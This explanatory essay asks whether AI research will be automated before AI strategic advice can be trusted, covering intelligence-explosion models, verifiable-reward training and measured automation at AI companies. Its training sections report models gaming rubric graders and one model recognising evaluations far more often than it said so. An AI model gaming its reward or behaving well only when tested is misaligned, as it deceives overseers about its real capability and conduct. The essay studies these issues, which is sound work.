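# Will AI research be automated before AI strategic judgment can be trusted?

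## What is being compared, and why would the order matter?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Programmers hand much of their coding to AI agents, programs that work through a task over many steps, and the companies want to automate more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Meanwhile, governments must decide which AI systems to permit and on what terms, and AI may come to advise on those decisions too. The lag argument is that AI will automate AI research before anyone has good grounds to trust AI advice, so progress will speed up sharply while the people who must steer it still depend on slow, unaided human judgment.

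### From writing code to choosing experiments

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into stages: thinking up ideas and deciding which to pursue, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging the code and assembling the data), running them, and analysing the results. The same work can also be ranked by how much it leaves the researcher to decide. Coding ranks lowest, because somebody else has already decided what the program should do. Running experiments comes next, and involves spreading a job across many machines, watching a large training run for signs of failure, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Choosing experiments ranks highest, because the researcher has to decide which of many possible projects deserves scarce computing time, what a disappointing result means, and when to drop a line of work. Skill at this is usually called research taste.

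Each research task can be automated to different degrees, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI researchers that do everything. "AI research automation" here means the far end of that range, where AI systems do the work, from writing code to choosing experiments, with little or no human labour. A usable test, from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is whether the AI could stand in for any remote research worker at a company that advances the state of the art. Automation need not progress in order from coding to choosing experiments, though. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

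### What good advice consists of

Strategic judgment is the ability to advise well on large, uncertain decisions that are hard to reverse. Suppose a company asks a government for a licence to release a powerful new model that would speed up the design of medicines but might also help someone design a pathogen. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, no later government can recall it.

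An adviser on this licence needs several abilities that do not always go together. One is forecasting how likely serious misuse is within two years, and how soon a foreign competitor will release an equally capable model without asking anyone. Another is policy analysis, which involves comparing the effects of a refusal, a full licence, and a staged release with audits, and judging whether the regulator has enough staff to notice a breach. The adviser also needs judgment about values, to decide how many delayed cures are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic, and whether people in other countries count as much as voters at home.

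An excellent forecaster could still be unable to help the minister decide about the licence. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives this gap as one of several reasons institutions have been slow to adopt forecasting (Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it). A forecast is about whether Y will happen, while a strategic decision is about whether to do X. The decision is also harder to check. We eventually see whether a forecast was right, but we never see what would have happened had the government decided otherwise, and there is no established correct answer for how to weigh cures against epidemics.

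### Three dates

Three events are easily confused, though they may be years apart. The automation date is when AI systems first do AI research with little or no human labour. The quality date is when AI advice on decisions like the licence actually becomes good, say as good as the best human advisers' advice. The trust date is when a careful decision-maker has sound evidence that the advice is good, and only then is it fully trustworthy.

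By definition, the trust date cannot come before the quality date, and it may come much later. If an AI advises against the licence and its warning comes true, it may have been right by luck, and large irreversible decisions are too rare to build a long record. Even a good record may not persuade people. According to the LessWrong essay, past average performance means little to someone making a single high-stakes decision. Evidence that AI advice is already good therefore establishes only the quality date, while the lag argument depends on the interval from the automation date to the trust date.

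The order could also be favourable. Chan and colleagues note that AI forecasting could help a government anticipate when and how malicious actors might use AI to build weapons. If forecasting is easier to automate than the weapons-related abilities themselves, automated research brings better defences at any given level of danger. The lag argument rests on the assumption that the opposite order holds for strategic advice in general.

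### The intelligence explosion, and the version that needs only software

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In the current version of the argument, training a frontier AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an automated researcher can use the same machines to run many copies. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier system, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies would look for ways to improve AI, the improved systems would do more and better research, and the cycle would repeat.

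Sceptics usually answer that better AI needs more chips, and chip factories take years to build. But developers can also improve AI through software, meaning training methods, data, the internal design of the system, and the tools and prompts around it. Eth and Davidson hold the hardware fixed and ask whether software improvements alone could keep the loop going.

In their toy model, progress speeds up if the research effort needed to double software efficiency grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows down if it grows by more. The model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of progress doubles the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If ideas get harder to find quickly, the next doubling might take six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after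 that would take eighteen papers, and four researchers would need four and a half months. If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. An infinite series of doublings would then fit within eight months, though real progress would hit physical limits long before that.

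Eth and Davidson express this with one number, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. Each software doubling multiplies the total effort required by 2^(1/r), so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. It also has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days.

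Nobody knows r for automated AI research. For image-recognition software between 2012 and 2022, the research group Epoch estimated a middle value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to between 1 and 4, because such estimates miss improvements made after the main training run and gains in what the systems can do. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made that progress with growing computing power for experiments, which fixed hardware would not provide. Both adjustments are rough guesses, and the final range includes values on both sides of the tipping point. Training each new generation also takes months, which they expect to delay an explosion more than prevent it. If the first run took two months and each later run were a tenth shorter than the one before, any number of generations would fit into twenty months. They put the overall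 probability of a software intelligence explosion, with hardware fixed and no human decision to stop it, at between 30 and 60 per cent.

Even a fizzle would bring rapid progress. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this to the recent pace of the whole field, except that it would start from systems already able to replace AI researchers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, records disagreement over how likely any of this is but concludes that the possibility of major strategic surprise warrants preparation now.

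### A century in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case that fast AI progress would be a problem for decision-makers in particular. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

Their argument does not depend on the software loop. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4 per cent for human researchers, so once the two are equal, the total would grow at roughly the AI rate. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for duplicated work among parallel researchers, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require about a 600-fold increase in research effort. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped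 growing and no feedback loop appears, still yields an increase of about ten million-fold. They accept that drug trials and particle physics would stay slow, and raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to cover such delays. The margin is still wide, but it depends on efficiency gains continuing for a decade after AI matches human researchers, which past trends do not guarantee.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century at ten times its speed. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with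 far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, history would run faster and end in the same place. But better technology does not make people think ten times faster, and parliaments and regulators keep to their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that technology changes as it did from 1925 to 2025 while every person is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

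They use the term "grand challenges" for the decisions that would follow, meaning developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth could fit in a single large aircraft hangar. A dictator with an automated army would no longer need the loyalty of human soldiers. If AI systems deserve moral consideration, somebody has to decide what rights they have, and giving each running copy one vote would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. The first country to exploit the resources of the Solar System might gain a lead that no rival could close. In each case, the effects of an early choice could last a very long time.

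### Could the decisions wait?

An obvious reply, which MacAskill and Moorhouse raise themselves, is to leave all this to later and better AI. On this view, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend, it will take over and the other problems will not matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They see limited value in searching by hand now for drugs that AI may soon find faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology for later.

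A more careful version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the handover shortly after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times today's, with a best guess of about five years from now and a range of one and a half to fifteen. Work done now on a question that could wait until then may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, so today's few strategists should concentrate on what people need to understand sooner. For example, threats to political checks and balances from early AI should come before the question of how to divide up galaxies.

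This reply holds only if the hundredfold capacity arrives in time. The essay admits that this is uncertain, and that an awful lot might happen first if strategic research comes relatively late as a capability. One commenter argued that if there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do overwhelming work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 per cent chance that it will do almost none, then work on the question today keeps about half its value. If the chance of overwhelming work is 90 per cent, today's work keeps a tenth. The commenter thought it hard to be more than 90 per cent sure for most questions, partly because engineering ability might take off well before conceptual and philosophical ability. One of the essay's writers disagreed, and compared the case to people before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have predicted that people would do far more thinking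 about space before anyone went to the moon.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the order matters mainly because some problems can't be left for better AI to solve later. A group inside a government or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever better AI came later. Some bargains are available only while the outcome is in doubt. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources from superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it, but whoever has already won has no reason to share. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and officials may be slow to use good advice. They could already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers who are loyal or whom they know personally.

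These answers support the lag argument to different degrees. Slow treaties and stubborn officials would cause trouble even if AI gave excellent advice on the day AI research was automated. The seizure of power supports the argument more strongly, because the danger there is AI that can help plotters before it can help everyone else stop them.

### The lag argument

The argument has four premises.

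1. Skills with checkable results advance first.
2. Those skills suffice to automate AI research.
3. Good judgment does not come along with them quickly.
4. Important decisions fall due in the interval.

Developers can test a computer program automatically and train an AI on the result, but they cannot do this with a recommendation about a licence. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the same forum as the Bloomberg essay, similarly forecasts that most areas of AI capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback signals and relies more on engineering than on new insight. The writer spent about a week on the forecast and calls the model behind it very uncertain. Skills that are easy to check would lose their lead if developers found training signals nearly as good for the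 other skills. Forecasting is the most likely place to find such signals because, as Forethought's *Design sketches* notes, questions resolve and developers can score the predictions.

The inference from those skills to full automation is weakest for the highest-level research work, such as choosing experiments. If that work takes a kind of taste that automatic checks do not train, human researchers remain the bottleneck, and AI research will not be fully automated until AI judgment improves. The two dates would then move closer together, because whatever finally gave AI that taste might also give it some strategic judgment.

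Good judgment might also come quickly, in either of two ways. General ability could lift every skill at once, so that an AI good enough to run a laboratory was already a good adviser. Or the automated researchers, once they existed, could turn to building better advisers and finish within weeks. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* is optimistic about the first steps. It maps out the tasks that strategic thinking seems to require and judges them all "very doable" as software projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who are also hopeful, suggest that AI could earn trust through a record of forecasts and verifiable answers, and that the trust might then extend to questions nobody can easily verify. The main reason for doubt, given in the *Design sketches*, is that base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, help least on some of the questions that matter most. Even if the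 optimists are right about all this, they have only shown that AI judgment could become good sooner, and would need a separate argument that it could be trusted sooner.

The interval might be too short for many decisions to fall due, or a fizzle might give institutions enough time to respond at their ordinary speed. People could also postpone the deadlines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System until societies have had time to deliberate with the help of better AI, and they discuss ways to slow the intelligence explosion. Rivals would have to agree to either measure before they had good AI advice to help them reach agreement.

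## Why is a skill easier to train when its results can be checked?

The first premise of the lag argument, that skills with checkable results advance first, comes from how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, developers set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a test passes or a proof is correct, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

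### One round of training

Suppose a model is being trained to write a function that sorts a list of dates, and the developer has a set of tests the function must pass. The model writes four attempts, which differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. A checker runs the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The training program subtracts the group's average, 0.5, from each score, which leaves differences, called advantages, of +0.5, -0.5, -0.5 and +0.5. The program then adjusts the model so that the choices in the first and fourth attempts become slightly more likely and those in the second and third slightly less likely. A cap limits how far one round can move any probability. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calculates advantages in the same way, in a variant of a popular method called group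 relative policy optimisation.

If three of the four attempts had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of only +0.25, and the one failure -0.75. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the round. A model that solves a task half the time gets a mix of passes and failures in seven rounds out of eight, but one that solves it once in a hundred tries gets a mix in only about one round in twenty-five. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model can solve sometimes but not reliably.

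The tests alone are enough to train the skill, and a computer can run them millions of times. Nobody has to write a model answer or explain why an attempt failed.

### What makes a check useful

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and lists five properties of a good check: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the score can rank solutions by quality. A pass-or-fail test meets the last condition once a developer averages its results over many problems.

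The check must also be hard to game, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, including tricks. Training needs plenty of fresh problems too, or the model may memorise the answers.

| Property | Unit tests of code | Formal proofs | Forecasts | Policy memos | Philosophical arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Yes, for what the tests cover | Yes, once the claim is in formal language | Yes, if the question is precise | Partly, since good judges disagree | The logic is, the premises usually aren't |
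| Fast | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Weeks to years, or at once for past events | Years, if ever | No date on which an answer arrives |
| Cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the event | No, experts must read them | No, experts must read them |
| Low in noise | Fairly, though tests miss some faults | Very | Poor for one forecast, good over hundreds | Poor, since luck affects the outcome | Poor, since experts disagree |
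| Hard to game | Partly, since bad code can pass weak tests | Very | Yes for future events, but past answers can leak | No, since polished writing sways readers | No, since polished writing sways readers |
| Fresh problems | Plentiful | Plentiful | Limited by what happens in the world | Scarce | Scarce |

Forecasts are harder to check than code but easier to check than policy memos, because their outcomes are eventually known. Writing policy memos is hard to train partly because checking a memo takes far longer than writing it. Wei illustrates this kind of task with a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether that is good for the general population.

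Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. Wei points out that marking a maths competition is trivial with an answer key, and that good tests spare people the tedium of checking code by reading it. Nobody can prepare an answer key for the licence decision, because people disagree about the values involved.

### How well the claim has held up

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few of them for comparison. It is therefore good evidence that AI learns checkable tasks quickly, but weaker evidence that it learns other tasks slowly.

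Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same claim in a November 2025 essay that MarketNews reposted. He says an AI can practise a task only if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. He expects AI to improve rapidly at such tasks, perhaps surpassing the best human experts, while lagging at creative and strategic ones. For those, developers have to hope that ability carries over from other training, or use weaker methods such as imitating human examples.

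In an April 2026 post, also carried by MarketNews, Karpathy added a second factor to verifiability as an explanation for uneven ability. He calls it "training attention", roughly how much effort AI companies put into a skill. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an article about his talk, gives the example of a model that is superb at code but answers foolishly when asked whether to walk to a car wash fifty metres away. Coding is both checkable and very profitable, so models may be better at it partly because companies spend more on it. To that extent, more spending on policy advice would narrow the gap.

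Forecasters have overestimated the importance of clear success criteria before. Frey and Osborne's influential 2013 economics paper predicted that computers would do best where a programmer could specify the procedure and easily evaluate the result. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that deep learning proved this wrong, since language models do many tasks for which nobody wrote a procedure. Erdil thinks clear criteria may still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier. If so, premise 1 depends on current training methods, and a method that learned well from vague or infrequent feedback would weaken it.

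In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research, which makes AI more able, far more than alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Capability gains show up as scores that an automated researcher can optimise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best publicly reported model scored around 20 per cent when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models had passed 85 per cent by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable score for honesty or for willingness to accept correction. Alignment tests are also easier to game, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only then. In 29 per cent of transcripts from evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos model, probes of its internal workings found signs that it recognised it was being tested, although it mentioned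 this in only about 1 per cent.

Lermen goes too far in claiming that a model cannot fake high performance on capability tests. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the maintainers of real software projects would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. The tests overstate ability, but they still separate better attempts from worse ones, which is what training needs.

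### Training without a check

For something like a policy memo, developers have to use a proxy grader in place of a check on the result itself. One option is to have people compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to predict their preferences. This is expensive, and the second model tends to reward superficial features such as length. Another is to have a strong language model score each answer out of ten. A third, increasingly common since 2025, is a rubric, which lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain.

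Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, an essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. If a question has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. Training then proceeds as it does with unit tests, except that this score replaces the pass or fail.

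The best results came when the grader read the rubric and gave a single overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored 35.9 per cent, against 23.9 per cent for one trained on marks out of ten without a rubric. About a third of this gain disappeared when the stronger model wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers, so the method works best where good answers already exist.

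In the main comparison for the medical result, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, graded both the training and the final test, so a model that had only learned to get high grades from it would have looked better than it was. The improvement of up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science exam is more reliable evidence because the exam has an answer key.

A later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), again used GPT-4o-mini to grade a small model's answers, then had three of the strongest models recheck the marks. As training went on, more of the newly earned credit was undeserved. The share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. In these cases, the answer typically met only half of a two-part criterion, left the required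 point unstated, or was merely on the right topic. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not climb. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately produced the same kind of gaming by planting known biases in a grader.

A better grader does not fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the original model. When the three strong models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and it is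 much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a model can earn credit for safety by adding a stock line telling the reader to consult a doctor. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were AI models, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once, but the gap is large.

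A rubric for the licence memo would have the same weakness. It could easily require a mention of foreign competitors and staged release, but a criterion for whether the memo weighs them correctly would be hard to write.

Researchers are working on remedies. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the checklist keeps changing, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training. The most encouraging result is from Motwani and colleagues, who worked mainly on short fiction. A model can recognise a better story more easily than it can write one, so they have a frozen copy of the original model compare the stories in pairs. They also add a new criterion every 100 steps to change the target before the model learns to game it. Training on a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, while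 their method kept improving the model past 1,000. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

Motwani and colleagues also found that the gap between judging and writing was wider in the larger of the two models they tested, so stronger models may be able to teach themselves more. But while anyone can judge a short story by reading it, nobody can tell from reading a licence memo whether its advice will turn out well, so a model choosing between two memos has much less to go on.

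### Coding tasks that take months

Most of this evidence concerns tasks that a model can finish quickly. AI research also includes software projects that take people months, and coding may lose its advantage there. An instruction such as "build a better system for training across several data centres" is too vague for anyone to write all the tests in advance, and the engineers may work for weeks before they learn whether the design was sound. If automating such a project is about as hard as automating good policy advice, coding has no lead on these projects, and the lag argument depends on that lead.

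Current training methods have this weakness. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), developers usually base the reward for a long coding task only on the final code. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes two errors that result. If an attempt passes after fifty steps, training makes all fifty more likely, including ten that went down a dead end. If an attempt fails because of a blunder at step 40, training also makes a clever diagnosis at step 12 less likely. Researchers have methods for dividing credit among the steps more precisely, but a survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), finds that these methods have been tested on tasks of 5 to 30 rounds, while real coding agents often run for 50 to 100 or more.

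Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a fifty-step task about once in 200 tries, and nearly every group of four attempts scores all zeros. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for a simplified model. If the model starts with almost no chance of producing the right answer and training rewards only the final result, the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With a check after every step, it grows only in proportion to the length. If there are ten options at each of six steps, blind guessing finds the one right sequence about once in a million tries, while step-by-step checking needs at most sixty. The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer. Most programming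 tasks have many, so real training should be easier than this worst case.

The reply is that developers can often supply the missing checks. Engineers can test many parts of a large program separately. *SWE-MILE* lists one method that gives credit for each test passed and another that gives credit for each step that brings the code closer to a working state. *Rethinking verifiability* suggests that an agent may also be able to write checks for parts of a problem as it works. Practice on short tasks also helps with long ones, by making each step more reliable. Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent would lift success on the fifty-step task from one in 200 to three in five, so even a single score at the end would be informative. Many AI research projects, including some that begin with a vague goal, end in a number, such as the speed of a training run.

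Some tasks also look uncheckable only because the attempts are so bad. *Three years of progress* describes a test in which twelve models, released over three years, tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment where two programs debate which digit an image shows. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. But the models had been meeting more of a list of 14 requirements for a correct version since GPT-3.5, so the list could have served as a training signal years before any model succeeded. This was only one task, though, and a published paper already described the correct result. New research projects and policy memos have no such paper to copy.

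The reply works better for engineering than for choosing experiments. *From Reasoning to Agentic* groups judging whether an experiment was informative with judging whether a story is good, and calls assigning credit with such uncertain rewards "largely unsolved".

So premise 1 depends on how AI companies eventually train models for month-long projects. If they use more tests and milestones, little of that work will help with policy advice, and coding will keep its lead. If they need graders that can judge vague, half-finished work, they could use similar graders on memos. Researchers are trying both. *SWE-MILE* also describes a method in which one model writes a rubric for each programming problem and others judge the steps by it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone.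 Coding would still have an advantage under the mixed approach, because developers could use tests to catch a model gaming the rubric, and they have no such test for a memo.

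## How much of AI research is already automated?

Premise 2 of the lag argument is that skills with checkable results are enough to automate AI research. One test is how much of that research AI already does and what people still do. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. But code is only part of research, and a count of lines is little evidence of who decided what the code should do.

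### What the companies count

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

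In August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic made the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

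The index's main weakness is that a Claude model did the rating. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the rater may well do the same. The index also depends on a list of tasks from a single month, so it could miss new kinds of work that people take on as AI takes over the old ones. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to be only a rating error, unless the rater's standards changed during that time.

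In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September article from Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

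That figure leaves out failed tasks. If the agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30 without help. Four to eight hours is also a day's work at most, well short of the few days in OpenAI's definition. "Intern" may be a fair name for such a system, but it needs close supervision.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures what AI systems can do, whether or not companies use them for it. It gives them software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that completes 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 50 per cent of ten-hour tasks has an 80 per cent horizon of three hours and a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends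 the 80 per cent figure for deciding how much work to hand to an agent without review.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent but hardly affected the trend. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which The Decoder reported is the upper end of what METR's tests can measure.

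The reason is that METR's set has few long tasks. According to Metavert, it contains 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of these, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours, and there are too few harder tasks to show where the success rate drops to half. So the horizons are good evidence of rapid progress on tasks of up to about two working days, but weak evidence about longer ones.

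METR's time horizons also come from the kind of work that suits AI best. METR chose software engineering partly because success is clear and agents can check their own work. CSET notes that tests of AI rarely include "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, need a lot of background knowledge or involve other people. A two-day horizon on METR's tasks therefore does not mean that AI can do every two-day task in a researcher's job.

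### A research problem with a score

In a project from April 2026, Anthropic also compared AI agents with human researchers on an open problem in alignment, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with perfect supervision. For example, if the weak model scores 60 on a test and the perfectly supervised strong model would score 80, a method that brings the strong model to 75 has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

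According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the Claude agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap and two human researchers recovered 23 per cent. In the example, the agents would reach 79.4 and the people 64.6. The task went beyond coding, because the agents had to find methods that worked. But they had a number to maximise, so their results were easier to check than in most alignment problems. The result shows that AI can search for good ideas when it can test them quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can decide which problems are worth the effort.

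### Has research become faster?

If AI is doing a large share of the work, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

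The estimate is based largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other causes probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

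The result depends heavily on METR's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives two of METR's caveats: the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

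Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

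Staff report much bigger gains. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, however. In May, METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

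The amount of code is a more objective but less direct measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write longer code for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

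A twelvefold gain for individuals could coexist with a twofold gain for the company because the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the whole, a principle called Amdahl's law. If AI made half of a project twelve times faster and left the other half alone, the project would go only about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found such a limit in human attention. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

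### The case that little has changed

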